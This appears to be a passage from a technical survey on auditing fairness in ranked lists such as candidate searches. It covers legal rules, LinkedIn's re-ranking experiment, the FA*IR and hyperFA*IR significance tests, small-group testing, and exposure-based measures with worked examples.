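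Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, though ADP TotalSource (2026) notes that they must justify this and still publish the category's numbers. The city sets no pass mark. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law requires an audit but no particular action based on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

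In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it.

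The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule may not last. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, argues that they are unconstitutional. It argues that employers who face liability for unequal outcomes, whatever their intent, will start hiring by race to avoid it. However, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that good intentions do not excuse a job requirement that keeps out Black applicants and has no significant relation to the work, and Congress wrote that kind of liability into Title VII in 1991. The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

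The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared on June 9, 2026. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then deleted references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, plans to rescind its version. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that other agencies could go on applying their versions. Private plaintiffs and states can also still bring claims over unequal outcomes (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Employers therefore still have reason to calculate the ratio.

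### LinkedIn's experiment

The best-known use of these measures is in LinkedIn's Recruiter, a tool companies use to search for candidates. Geyik and colleagues built a step that reorders each search's results to bring their gender mix close to that of everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria. The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each place, a group's minimum is its target share of the list so far, rounded down, and its maximum is the same figure rounded up. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

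Applied to Ranking 1 with a 50% target, the algorithm takes A5, then has to take B5, then picks A4, then has to take B4, and continues to alternate. The result is Ranking 3, the order of the true scores. The algorithm recovers this order because the judges lowered every B's score by the same amount and the two groups are equally good. If the groups differed in quality, the same procedure would put some weaker candidates above stronger ones.

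For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed the reordered results to a randomly chosen half of its hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users and the original results to the rest.

| | Original ranking | Reordered ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which both genders met their minimum at every cut-off | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 results | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages from recruiters, and messages that candidates answered positively | baseline | within 1%, not statistically significant |

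A skew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. This improvement is expected because the algorithm enforces the rule that the first row measures. The informative results are that two-thirds of the original searches broke the rule and that recruiters sent about as many messages as before. However, the total number of messages does not show who received them or who got a job. The target also depends on the search criteria, so if those criteria screen out qualified women, the algorithm will reproduce the shortage.

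LinkedIn then extended the reordering to all Recruiter users worldwide, and its researchers described the company's wider approach in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023). The 2021 tests by Ghosh and colleagues showed that LinkedIn's kind of reordering can go badly wrong when the group labels are guesses. Such reordering now also faces a legal objection in the United States, where the Office of Legal Counsel regards actions taken to change a racial balance as intentional discrimination against the group that loses places. The Office cites a court ruling that applied similar logic to sex. On that view, an employer may measure a shortfall in the top positions but takes a legal risk by reordering the list to remove it.

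## Testing whether a shortfall at the top could be chance

Two of the first five people in Ranking 1 are Bs, which gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.67 and fails the four-fifths rule. But if we shuffled the ten names at random, the first five would include two or fewer Bs half of the time. A shortfall is evidence of bias only if a process that ignores group would rarely produce one as large. Several statistical tests measure how often that would happen. They differ in how they model a fair process and in how they deal with the many possible cut-offs.

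### Why a fair process gives uneven tops

If the equal-merit assumption holds and the judges have no group bias, group has nothing to do with rank. The ranking then puts the five As and five Bs in random order. There are 252 ways to arrange them in ten places, all equally likely. The number of Bs in the first four places varies like this:

| Bs in the first four places | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
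| Share of random orders | 2.4% | 23.8% | 47.6% | 23.8% | 2.4% |

An even split occurs in fewer than half of the orders. Ranking 1 has one B in the first four places, and 26% of random orders have one or none. This 26% is a p-value, the probability that a fair process gives a result at least as bad for the group as the one observed. The auditor compares it with a significance level chosen beforehand. At a level of 10%, the auditor rejects the idea that the process is fair if the p-value is 10% or less, and accepts that up to one fair ranking in ten will fail the test. Ranking 1's p-value is well above 10%, so it passes when only the first four places are tested.

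### A test at every cut-off

Someone who may choose the cut-off after seeing the results can make a single test pass, just as with the ratio. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA*IR*, therefore test every cut-off from 1 to *k*. They model a fair process as a series of coin tosses. Each place goes to the protected group with probability *p*, the target share, and otherwise to the other group. The number of protected people in the first *k* places then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of *y* or fewer is

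$$F(y; k, p) = \sum_{j=0}^{y}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

With a target of 0.5, the chance of no Bs in the first three places is 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is above 10%, so the test allows it. The chance of none in the first four is 6.3%, so a ranking needs at least one B by then. Repeating this for every cut-off gives a table of minimum counts, which rise at these places:

| First places | Minimum number of Bs | Chance of fewer in a fair process | Bs in Ranking 1 |
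|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.3% | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 6.3% | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 9.0% | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 7.3% | none (the list has ten places) |

Once the table exists, an auditor only has to count. Ranking 1 meets every minimum.

Zehlike and colleagues apply such a table to searches on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. The first ten results for "economist" included one woman, in first place, and the first ten for "copywriter" included one, in seventh. With a target of 40%, the table requires at least one woman in the first five and at least two in the first nine, so both lists fail.

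### Correcting for many tests

At each place, at most 10% of fair rankings fall below the minimum count, but a ranking has to meet the minimum at every place, and different fair rankings fail at different places. With the minimums in the table above, 6.3% of fair rankings have failed by the fourth place, 9.4% by the seventh, 12.9% by the ninth and 14.6% by the twelfth. This share keeps growing in longer lists, so a test with a nominal error rate of 10% rejects far more than 10% of fair rankings there.

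The remedy is a stricter level at each cut-off, chosen so that 10% of fair rankings fail overall. The standard formula for independent tests, Šidák's correction, would set the level at 0.00105 for 100 cut-offs. That is much too strict here, because the tests overlap. The first 51 places contain the first 50, so a ranking that fails at one cut-off has often failed at the one before. Zehlike and colleagues instead calculate the probability that a fair ranking fails anywhere. They go down the list in blocks, from one rise in the minimum count to the next, and keep track of how likely each number of protected people is among the rankings that have not yet failed. They then search for the level that brings the total to 10%. For a target of 0.5, they get:

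| Length of the list | Level for each cut-off |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0313 |
| 100 | 0.0207 |
| 1,000 | 0.0096 |
| 1,500 | 0.0084 |

At a significance level of 0.0207, the first B must appear by sixth place instead of fourth, and the first 100 places must include at least 40 Bs instead of 44.

The original method failed for very short lists with low targets. Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020) explain and correct this problem in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*. Because counts are whole numbers, a tiny change in the significance level usually leaves the table of minimum counts unchanged, and only a limited number of tables exist for a given list. Their search therefore moves between tables instead of levels and stops at the one with the failure rate closest to the desired 10%.

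### Reordering a list until it passes

FA\*IR can also change a ranking. It sorts the protected group and the other group into separate queues, best first, and fills the list from the top. If the table requires another protected person at the next place, the best remaining protected person gets it. Otherwise, the best remaining person from either queue gets it. People from the same group stay in their original order.

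LinkedIn's method turned Ranking 1 into Ranking 3, but FA\*IR would leave Ranking 1 unchanged because it already passes. If a list of 100 people began with 20 As, FA\*IR with a target of 0.5 would put the best B in sixth place and the next in ninth, while LinkedIn's method would alternate the groups from the start. FA\*IR gives the group the smallest number of places that chance could plausibly explain, which is less than its target.

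An experiment on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants shows the gap. Zehlike and colleagues ranked the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending, as if to choose people for a pardon. Black defendants made up 25% of that list when it was ranked by score alone and 46% after FA\*IR with a target of 50%. One person fell 319 places. In a German credit data set, the share of people under 25 in the top 100 rose from 9% to 15%, and the largest drop was seven places.

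The reordered COMPAS list kept 98.6% of the original's quality by a standard measure of search quality that gives the top places the most weight. Zehlike and colleagues' own measures are based on the person who loses most. In the worst cases, on scores scaled from 0 to 1, someone in the list scored 0.20 higher than a person ranked above them, and someone left out scored 0.11 higher than a person who got in. All these figures assume the original scores are accurate. If the scores are biased, some of the measured loss may be a correction. A later section covers how FA\*IR affects the errors in rankings recovered from comparisons.

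### Drawing from a fixed pool

The coin-toss model assumes that neither group runs out, and in a pool of ten people both soon do. If the first two places go to As, three As and five Bs remain, so in a random order the next person is a B with probability 5/8, not 1/2. *hyperFA*IR* models a fair process in this way, as drawing people at random without putting them back. For a pool of *n* people, of whom *n<sub>B</sub>* are protected, the number in the first *k* places follows the hypergeometric distribution:

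$$P(Y_k \le y) = \sum_{j=0}^{y}\frac{\binom{n_B}{j}\binom{n-n_B}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For the first four places of Ranking 1, there are 5 ways to choose four people with no Bs and 50 ways to choose four with one B, out of 210, which gives the 26% above. The two models compare as follows:

| First places of Ranking 1 | Bs | p-value, fixed pool | p-value, coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
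| 4 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Both models give 0.50 at every odd cut-off up to nine. Their results differ more as the list takes up more of the pool, and the difference starts to matter once the list covers more than about a tenth of it. The coin-toss model is still the practical choice when the pool is very large or its size is unknown, as with the first ten results from a search engine.

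Using a fixed pool changes the test result for the XING economists. The search returned 40 profiles, 11 of which belong to women. If we draw ten of those 40 at random, we get one woman or none 15% of the time, so the list passes. It failed earlier because the target was 40%, well above women's share of the results. For a target other than the pool share, *hyperFA*IR gives protected people extra weight in the draw. If they make up 30% of the pool and the target is 50%, each protected person counts 2.33 times as much as anyone else. This meets the target at the first place, but the expected share then drifts back towards 30% further down the list.

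Testing every cut-off again requires a correction, and the method gets it by simulation:

1. Shuffle the group labels at random, a million times or more.
2. For each shuffled list, calculate the p-value at every cut-off and keep the smallest.
3. Find the value that only 10% of these smallest p-values fall below. This is the corrected level for each cut-off.
4. Find the smallest p-value of the real ranking, and count the share of shuffled lists whose smallest p-value is as low or lower.

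The share in the last step is the fairness score, a p-value for the whole ranking. A low score means that a random order would rarely look so unfavourable. For 100 people, 30 of them protected, the corrected level is 1.59%. About 1.5 million shuffles are enough to estimate the probabilities to within 0.001.

Testing every cut-off from the top also tests every cut-off from the bottom, because the pool contains a fixed number of Bs. If the first four places have too few, the last six must have too many, and the two results have exactly the same probability. *hyperFA*IR* proves this for the two-sided test, which looks for both shortfalls and excesses. The coin-toss model does not guarantee it. Testing the bottom matters when people low on the list lose something further, such as a place on a waiting list.

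### Three university cohorts

*hyperFA*IR* tests this on three cohorts of students, ranked by grade point average, at an elite university that had recently admitted more students from low-income families through a government scholarship.

| Protected group | Pattern in the ranking | Fairness score | Coin-toss model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of low socioeconomic status, 58% of the cohort | too few near the top, except at the very top | 4.11% | also rejects |
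| Students of low socioeconomic status, 32% of the cohort | in proportion | above 70% | also accepts |
| Women | too many, except at the very top | 1.68% | accepts |

A score of 4.11% means that about one random order in 24 would look as bad for the group. In the third cohort, about the bottom 30% of the list were all men. The coin-toss model does not flag this as unusual because it treats one group running out as normal, with the remaining places going automatically to the other group. When the auditor draws from a fixed pool instead, an all-male bottom 30% is very unlikely.

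Three tests at the 10% level would give at least one false alarm 27% of the time if all three rankings were in random order. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, giving 3.3% here. The women's result would still be significant at that level, but the 4.11% result would not. The same problem arises within a single ranking if the auditor tests many groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the correction for groups that do not overlap, but does not cover cases such as Black women and Latina women, where one person can belong to both. The correction still limits false alarms when groups overlap, but it can be stricter than necessary and miss real disparities.

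### Why the test passes Ranking 1

The smallest p-value across all cut-offs in Ranking 1 is 0.22, well above the usual significance levels. The ranking's fairness score is 0.38, because 96 of the 252 possible arrangements contain a shortfall at least as unlikely. The test therefore accepts Ranking 1, even though we biased it by taking 1.5 points off every B's score.

The test has low statistical power, the probability of rejecting when the process really is unfair. With ten people, the corrected test at the 10% level rejects only ten of the 252 arrangements, those in which the first four people are all As or the last four are all Bs. If it also rejected the next most extreme arrangements, 14% of fair rankings would fail. Four As reach the top only if the judges take more than three points off every B, so that B5 looks worse than A2, the fourth-best A, and the test misses any smaller bias.

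The test's power grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose the pool contains several copies of our ten, and the judges have the same 1.5-point bias against Bs. The top fifth of the ranking is then all As, because every A with a true score of 5 or 4 ranks ahead of the best Bs.

| People in the ranking | As before the first B | Chance of this in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 22% |
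| 20 | 4 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 8 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 20 | about 1 in 11 million |

At 40 people the result is significant even with the strict Bonferroni correction for 40 cut-offs, which sets the level at 0.25%.

These tests use only the final order, so only ranking more people can increase their power. More comparisons from the judges would not help, because Ranking 1 already assumes an unlimited number of them. An auditor with several short lists from the same judges can combine them. If the auditor decided in advance to look at the first two places, and three separate lists of ten like ours each had no B there, random orders would produce that result about 1.1% of the time.

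In very large lists, by contrast, even a small shortfall can be statistically significant. Suppose half of 10,000 people are Bs, and the top half of the list includes 2,400 Bs and 2,600 As. The selection-rate ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, but a random order would put 2,400 or fewer Bs in the top half only about once in 30,000 tries. The shortfall is almost certainly not chance, though it may be too small to matter. Because a p-value depends on both the size of the shortfall and the amount of data, an auditor also needs the top-k share to judge the size.

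### Small groups

Even a long list may include few members of some groups, especially when the auditor combines categories such as race, age and sex. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test for small groups. The paper covers a model's yes-or-no predictions, but we can treat a place in the top *k* as a yes. The measure is the group's selection rate minus everyone else's.

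The auditor counts the selected and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a Wald test, which assumes that the estimated difference follows a bell curve around the true difference. The test rejects the hypothesis of no difference if the 95% interval around the estimate excludes zero.

If any count is below 30, the method uses a Bayesian test. It starts from the assumption that all possible sets of rates are equally likely, which amounts to adding one person to each of the four counts. It then draws many sets of rates that fit the data, calculates the difference for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the first five places of Ranking 1, the selection rate is 40% for Bs and 60% for As, a difference of −0.2. The interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.3, so the data fit both a severe disadvantage and a considerable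 advantage. (The method treats selections as independent, whereas in a top five each place that a B gains is one that an A loses, so the figures are approximate.)

The Wald test fails badly for small groups because it estimates uncertainty from the observed rate. If nobody in a group is selected, the observed rate is zero and so is the estimated uncertainty. Ferrara and colleagues show this with a model that predicts high incomes in the Adult data.

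| Group | Members in the test data | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to +0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to +0.041 | −0.176 to +0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

With only two girls, the Wald test estimates the group's disadvantage to within about one percentage point. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gives the same interval, which is far too narrow. The Bayesian interval includes zero. By the bottom row, the Wald and Bayesian methods agree.

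Switching to the Wald test at a count of 30 is a rule of thumb, but the results hardly depend on it. Across 20 random splits of Adult and all its subgroups, the method found 1,159 violations when it switched at a count of 1, 1,098 at 10, and 1,097 at 30. The extra violations at low counts are probably false alarms. The Bayesian test's starting assumption affects the interval for a group of two, but hardly at all for groups of several hundred.

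Ferrara and colleagues also compared their size-adaptive test with the common practice of flagging any difference larger than 0.1. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the 20 splits, depending on which people were in the test data, while the size-adaptive test never did. For one large group in Adult, the difference was below 0.1, so only the size-adaptive test flagged it. Since nobody knows the right answer for real data, the advantage of the test in these cases is its consistency.

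For very small groups, no result can be significant. If a model rejects half of all people, at least nine members of a group of ten must be rejected before the test finds a disadvantage at the 5% level. If the model rejects 90% of people, the group needs at least 35 members for the test to find a disadvantage, even when all of them are rejected. The second case is more common in hiring, because employers often select a small fraction of applicants. An auditor should calculate the minimum group size before testing, because a pass for a smaller group gives no information about fairness.

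### What a rejection shows

A rejection shows that group and rank are related more strongly than in a random order, but not why. In the university cohorts, students of low socioeconomic status may have lower grades because their schools prepared them less well, because lecturers marked them unfairly, or because they had to work while studying. *hyperFA*IR* calls the ranking unfair because it assumes that rank should not depend on group. An auditor who does not assume equal merit could accept the same p-value but disagree that the ranking is unfair.

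An auditor needs information about individuals to separate bias from real differences in merit. Ferrara's CONDOR uses their qualifications, while *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) uses their later performance. Someone who sorts candidates only by expected performance should, on average, place better performers higher, whatever their group. If people ranked directly below members of another group systematically outperform them, swapping their positions would improve the list, and the ranking is biased. In Ranking 1, each of the four discordant pairs has an A directly above a better B. With true scores as the measure of performance, and enough similar lists to rule out luck, the outcome test would detect bias that the counts don't show.

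Roth and colleagues tried the test on a LinkedIn algorithm that decides which users to notify about a job. Men ranked directly below women had better outcomes than those women, so the algorithm was underrating men relative to women, and a direct check of its scores confirmed this. The outcome test also has limited power, because neighbours on a list can differ in quality by more than the bias. If the judges took only half a point off every B, our ten people would be ranked exactly as in Ranking 3, with no discordant pairs, and no test of the order could reveal the bias.

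## Weighting positions by the attention they receive

When k is 5, the top-k share counts fifth place as equal to first and ignores sixth. But most readers look at the first name, and usually fewer look at each name further down. Exposure measures give every place a weight that represents the attention it gets. The auditor then doesn't have to choose a cut-off, but does have to decide how quickly the weights fall, and that choice can change the result just as much.

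### Exposure difference and exposure ratio

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define a person's exposure as the fraction of users who look at the position that person holds. Few auditors can observe this fraction, so most use a formula from research on search engines, where *k* is the rank:

$$b(k) = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
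|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.289 |

A group's exposure is the average weight of its members' places. The exposure difference is the protected group's exposure minus the other group's, and the exposure ratio is the protected group's exposure divided by the other group's. In Ranking 1, the Bs hold places 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, which gives them an exposure of 0.362. The As have an exposure of 0.547. The difference is −0.185 and the ratio is 0.66, so the average B gets about two-thirds of the attention that the average A gets.

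Some papers count ranks from 0 and write the weight as 1/log₂(rank + 2), which gives the same numbers. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), for example, counts from 0. The two conventions are easy to mix up. An analyst who counts from 1 but adds 2 gets a ratio of 0.78 for Ranking 1 instead of 0.66.

| Ranking | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Difference | Ratio |
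|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | 0.547 | 0.362 | −0.185 | 0.66 |
| Rankings 2 and 3 | 0.504 | 0.404 | −0.100 | 0.80 |
| Every B below every A | 0.590 | 0.319 | −0.271 | 0.54 |

Rankings 2 and 3 get the same value because exposure, like the top-k share, depends only on group and position. Even Ranking 3, which follows the true scores, is some way from equal exposure, because the As are placed first in every tie and first place gets much more exposure than second. For the groups to get almost equal exposure in a single list of ten, the group in first place would also have to take sixth, seventh, ninth and tenth.

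### What counts as a large difference

Ranking 1's difference of −0.185 is 68% of the worst possible value for five As and five Bs, which is −0.271, although it looks small on a scale that could in principle run from −1 to 1.

The worst possible value depends on group sizes. If only one of the ten people is protected and comes last, the difference is −0.184, almost the same as for Ranking 1, though no ranking could place that person lower. If the same person comes first, the difference is +0.606. The scale is lopsided because first place is much further above the average weight than last place is below it. An auditor who sees −0.184 for a small minority could therefore mistake an extreme result for a moderate one. Schumacher and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated lists of 100.

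The difference also depends on the length of the list. With 50 As and 50 Bs, putting every B in the bottom half gives a difference of −0.097. This is closer to zero than the −0.100 of Ranking 3, where the Bs' only disadvantage is that they lose ties.

This is a common problem with fairness measures. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that researchers often don't know which lists would get a measure's fairest and unfairest scores, and sometimes don't even state its theoretical range. A simple remedy is to divide the difference by the worst possible value for a list with the same groups. Ranking 3 then scores 37%, Ranking 1 scores 68%, and the list with its only protected person in last place scores 100%.

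### Exposure in proportion to merit

Equal exposure is a reasonable target if both groups are equally good. If they are not, an auditor may prefer attention to follow merit, but simply sorting by merit can turn a small lead into a large advantage. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job, each with a relevance score equal to the share of employers who would find them relevant. The three men score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men first, so the women get 45% less exposure although they are only 0.03 less relevant on average. (The paper gives 30%, which is closer to the absolute gap between the two groups' average exposure, 0.32.) Singh and Joachims point out that the men's lead could itself come from 3% of employers being prejudiced.

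Their first alternative, which they call disparate treatment, divides each group's exposure by its average relevance *Y*:

$$\text{Disparate treatment ratio} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(B)/Y(B)}{\text{Exposure}(A)/Y(A)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that both groups get attention in proportion to their average merit. The ratio for the women in the job example is 0.57. In our ten-person example, both groups have an average true score of 3, so dividing by merit leaves Ranking 1's ratio at 0.66.

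The ratio is unreliable when the auditor has only recovered scores, because the comparisons determine these only up to an added constant. Suppose the auditor chooses the constant so that the As average 3 and the Bs 1.5. The ratio for Ranking 1 is then (0.362/1.5) / (0.547/3), or 1.32, and the Bs seem to get more attention than they deserve. If the auditor adds 10 to every score, the averages become 13 and 11.5, the ratio falls to 0.75, and the Bs seem to get too little, although the ranking is the same. Any added constant above about 1.4 reverses the conclusion. With the usual convention that scores sum to zero, the Bs have a negative average and the ratio is −0.66, which can't be interpreted.

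Schumacher and colleagues saw such reversals in real data when they added constants to the relevance scores for five topics from the TREC competition in ranking Wikipedia articles. For two of the five, the protected group went from favoured to disadvantaged.

Multiplying every score by the same number does not change the ratio. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a person's strength *e<sup>s</sup>* is determined up to multiplication by a common constant, so a ratio calculated from strengths does not depend on the analyst's convention. But it does depend on treating *e<sup>s</sup>* as merit, which gives someone with a score of 5 about 2.7 times the merit of someone with a score of 4. On that scale, the Bs in Ranking 1 get 3.0 times the attention their recovered strength would justify, because the judges' bias has cut that strength to 22% of the As'. Disparate treatment is easiest to defend when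 relevance has a natural zero, as a probability does.

Dividing exposure by relevance also fails when a group's relevance is zero. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for individuals that takes two people, multiplies each one's exposure by the other's relevance, and compares the products. This avoids undefined results, but adding a constant still changes the result.

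Singh and Joachims' second alternative, disparate impact, uses expected clicks. They assume the chance of a click is the chance that a user looks at a person multiplied by that person's relevance. They then average the chance of a click over each group and divide by the group's average relevance. For our example, let a true score of 5 mean that everyone who sees the candidate clicks, 4 mean that 80% do, and so on.

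| Measure | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratio | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disparate treatment ratio | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Disparate impact is the only one of these measures that distinguishes Ranking 2, which lists the Bs from weakest to strongest, from Ranking 3. In Ranking 2, B5 gets few clicks in last place, and B1 benefits little from second place because few of the people who look at B1 click. However, the auditor needs a relevance score for every individual, and in the TREC data an added constant reversed this measure too.

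The name "disparate impact" is unfortunate because in US law the term concerns unequal selection rates regardless of merit, while click rates already depend on relevance. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) calls the term misleading for this reason and classifies the measure as another form of disparate treatment. It also places the measure with the "what you see is what you get" view of merit, so an auditor who assumes equal merit has little use for it unless true scores are available.

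### A group's share of all attention

*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) compares a group's share of the total attention with its share of the candidates. Other researchers call this attention-weighted rank fairness. The ten weights add up to 4.54. The Bs get 1.81 of that in Ranking 1, which is 40% against a target of 50%, and 45% in Ranking 3.

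Schumacher and colleagues compute a single score by subtracting from 1 the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two sets of shares. A fair ranking scores 1. With natural logarithms, Ranking 1 scores 0.995, and a ranking with every B at the bottom scores 0.989, which most readers would take for nearly perfect. The score also doesn't show which group gets too much attention, so it would be the same if the Bs had 60% of the attention. The shares, 40% against 50%, are much easier to interpret.

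An outside auditor rarely knows how users distribute their attention, so Sapiezynski and colleagues look for any plausible attention curve that would give the group its proper share of attention, within the margin of sampling error. If none exists, they call the ranking unfair.

They tried this on 412 lists of at least 100 candidates from a résumé search site, covering jobs such as bartender and software engineer in 20 US cities. For about 8% of the lists, no curve brought the genders within one standard error of their shares, and most of these lists disadvantaged women. A gap of one standard error is weak evidence, though, and every list had a curve that brought the genders within two. For every curve in the range they considered realistic, more lists under-represented women than men.

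### How quickly attention falls

The logarithmic weights fall slowly. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that in a list of 1,000, the last ten places together get as much weight as first place, though hardly anyone reads that far. They cite an estimate that the first Google result gets about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%, and that this remains largely true even when the order of the results is reversed. People therefore click on the top results partly because of their position.

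Many researchers use a geometric curve instead, in which each place gets a fixed fraction of the attention of the place above. With a fraction of 70%, the first of ten places gets 31% of the attention, close to the Google estimate. With 50%, the first place gets half.

| Attention curve | First place's share of attention | Exposure ratio, Ranking 1 | Exposure ratio, Ranking 3 | Exposure ratio, every B last |
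|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 22% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Geometric, 70% | 31% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Geometric, 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

At 70%, the average B in Ranking 1 gets 41% as much attention as the average A, instead of 66%. The exposure difference widens from −0.185 to −0.270. But the worst possible difference widens even more, to −0.461, so Ranking 1 is 58% of the way to the worst case instead of 68%. The steeper curve therefore makes Ranking 1 look worse if the auditor reports the ratio or the difference, but better if the auditor reports the difference as a share of the worst case.

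In Ranking 1, any curve that falls with rank puts the Bs behind, because they never outnumber the As at any cut-off. In other rankings, which group is ahead depends on the curve. Suppose one B comes first, followed by all five As and then the other four Bs. If each place gets 70% of the attention of the one above, the Bs get 40% of the total. If each place gets only 30% of the attention of the one above, the Bs' share rises to 70%.

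Sapiezynski and colleagues analysed 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating site. White profiles came first in 54% of the lists although they made up 48% of the profiles shown, but Black profiles were overrepresented in most of the other high positions. With a steep attention curve, more lists were unfair to Black users than to others, whereas if users looked at 30% to 45% of the results on average, more lists favoured Black users. Software guessed race from the photographs, and the researchers present the case as an illustration of their method, not an audit of the site.

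The right curve depends on the situation. For short lists, Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest assuming that users read everything, as an employer with ten CVs may well do. Every place then gets the same weight, and no order can be unfair. At the other extreme, *Equity of Attention* (2018) includes a model in which only first place gets any attention, as on Uber, which shows riders only the top match by default. The best source for the weights is data from the platform itself, and the same paper suggests estimating them from past clicks. However, outside auditors seldom have such data, and clicks are only a rough guide to what people look at.

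*Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (2023) applied fairness measures to book recommendations and found that the scores depended heavily on whether the books appeared in a list or a grid, and on the assumed browsing behaviour. Changing from a geometric model to a cascade model, in which users stop once they find something good, changed which recommendation system looked fairest. This makes published results hard to compare, because researchers use different attention curves in their measures. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) reviews measures that use logarithmic, geometric and cascade weights.

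Recent eye-tracking evidence suggests that some interfaces fit none of these models. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, analysed recordings of 87 people choosing films on 2,375 Netflix-like screens, each with ten rows of fifteen films. Attention fell from the top row to the bottom, as it does in web search, but did not fall in the expected way as people swiped along a row. People's chance of clicking a film they had looked at also varied with its position, which contradicts the assumption behind disparate impact that position affects only whether people look. However, the films in each row were in order of popularity, so the effects of position along a row are hard to separate from those of popularity. A single list of candidates is also much closer to web search than to rows of films.

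### Randomised rankings

A5 and B5 are equally good, but only one of them can be first. Under the logarithmic weights, the other gets 37% less attention. Diaz and colleagues therefore propose that a system should show different users different orders, and that auditors should measure each item's expected exposure, which is the average attention it gets over all the orders the system might show. Under their principle, items of the same relevance should get the same expected exposure. A fixed ranking breaks this rule whenever two items are equally relevant, since no two places get the same attention.

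If a system sorts our ten people by true score and tosses a coin for each of the five ties, it can produce 32 orders. The two people in each tie then have the same expected exposure, for example (1 + 0.631)/2 = 0.815 for A5 and B5, and 0.465 for A4 and B4. The difference in expected exposure between the groups is therefore zero.

Diaz and colleagues use these averages as targets when they evaluate a real system. Their error measure is the sum of the squared differences between each person's actual and target exposure. They use geometric and cascade attention in their calculations. With the logarithmic weights, the error is 0.07 for Ranking 3, 0.17 for Ranking 1 and 0.46 for Ranking 2. Unlike the exposure difference, this error distinguishes Ranking 2 from Ranking 3, but the auditor needs to know the true scores to calculate it.

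Breaking ties by coin toss would not help the Bs in Ranking 1, because the judges' bias leaves no ties in the recovered scores. Singh and Joachims use a stronger method. They compute the probability of each person appearing in each place that makes the ranking as useful as possible while giving the two groups equal exposure. They then convert these probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings and show each one to a fraction of users. In the job example, two rankings were enough, and a standard measure of usefulness fell by only 0.4%. However, the method ignores relevance when it equalises exposure. If the women's relevance were between 0.01 and 0.03, it would produce the same mixture, and about every second place would go to someone whom almost no employer wants.

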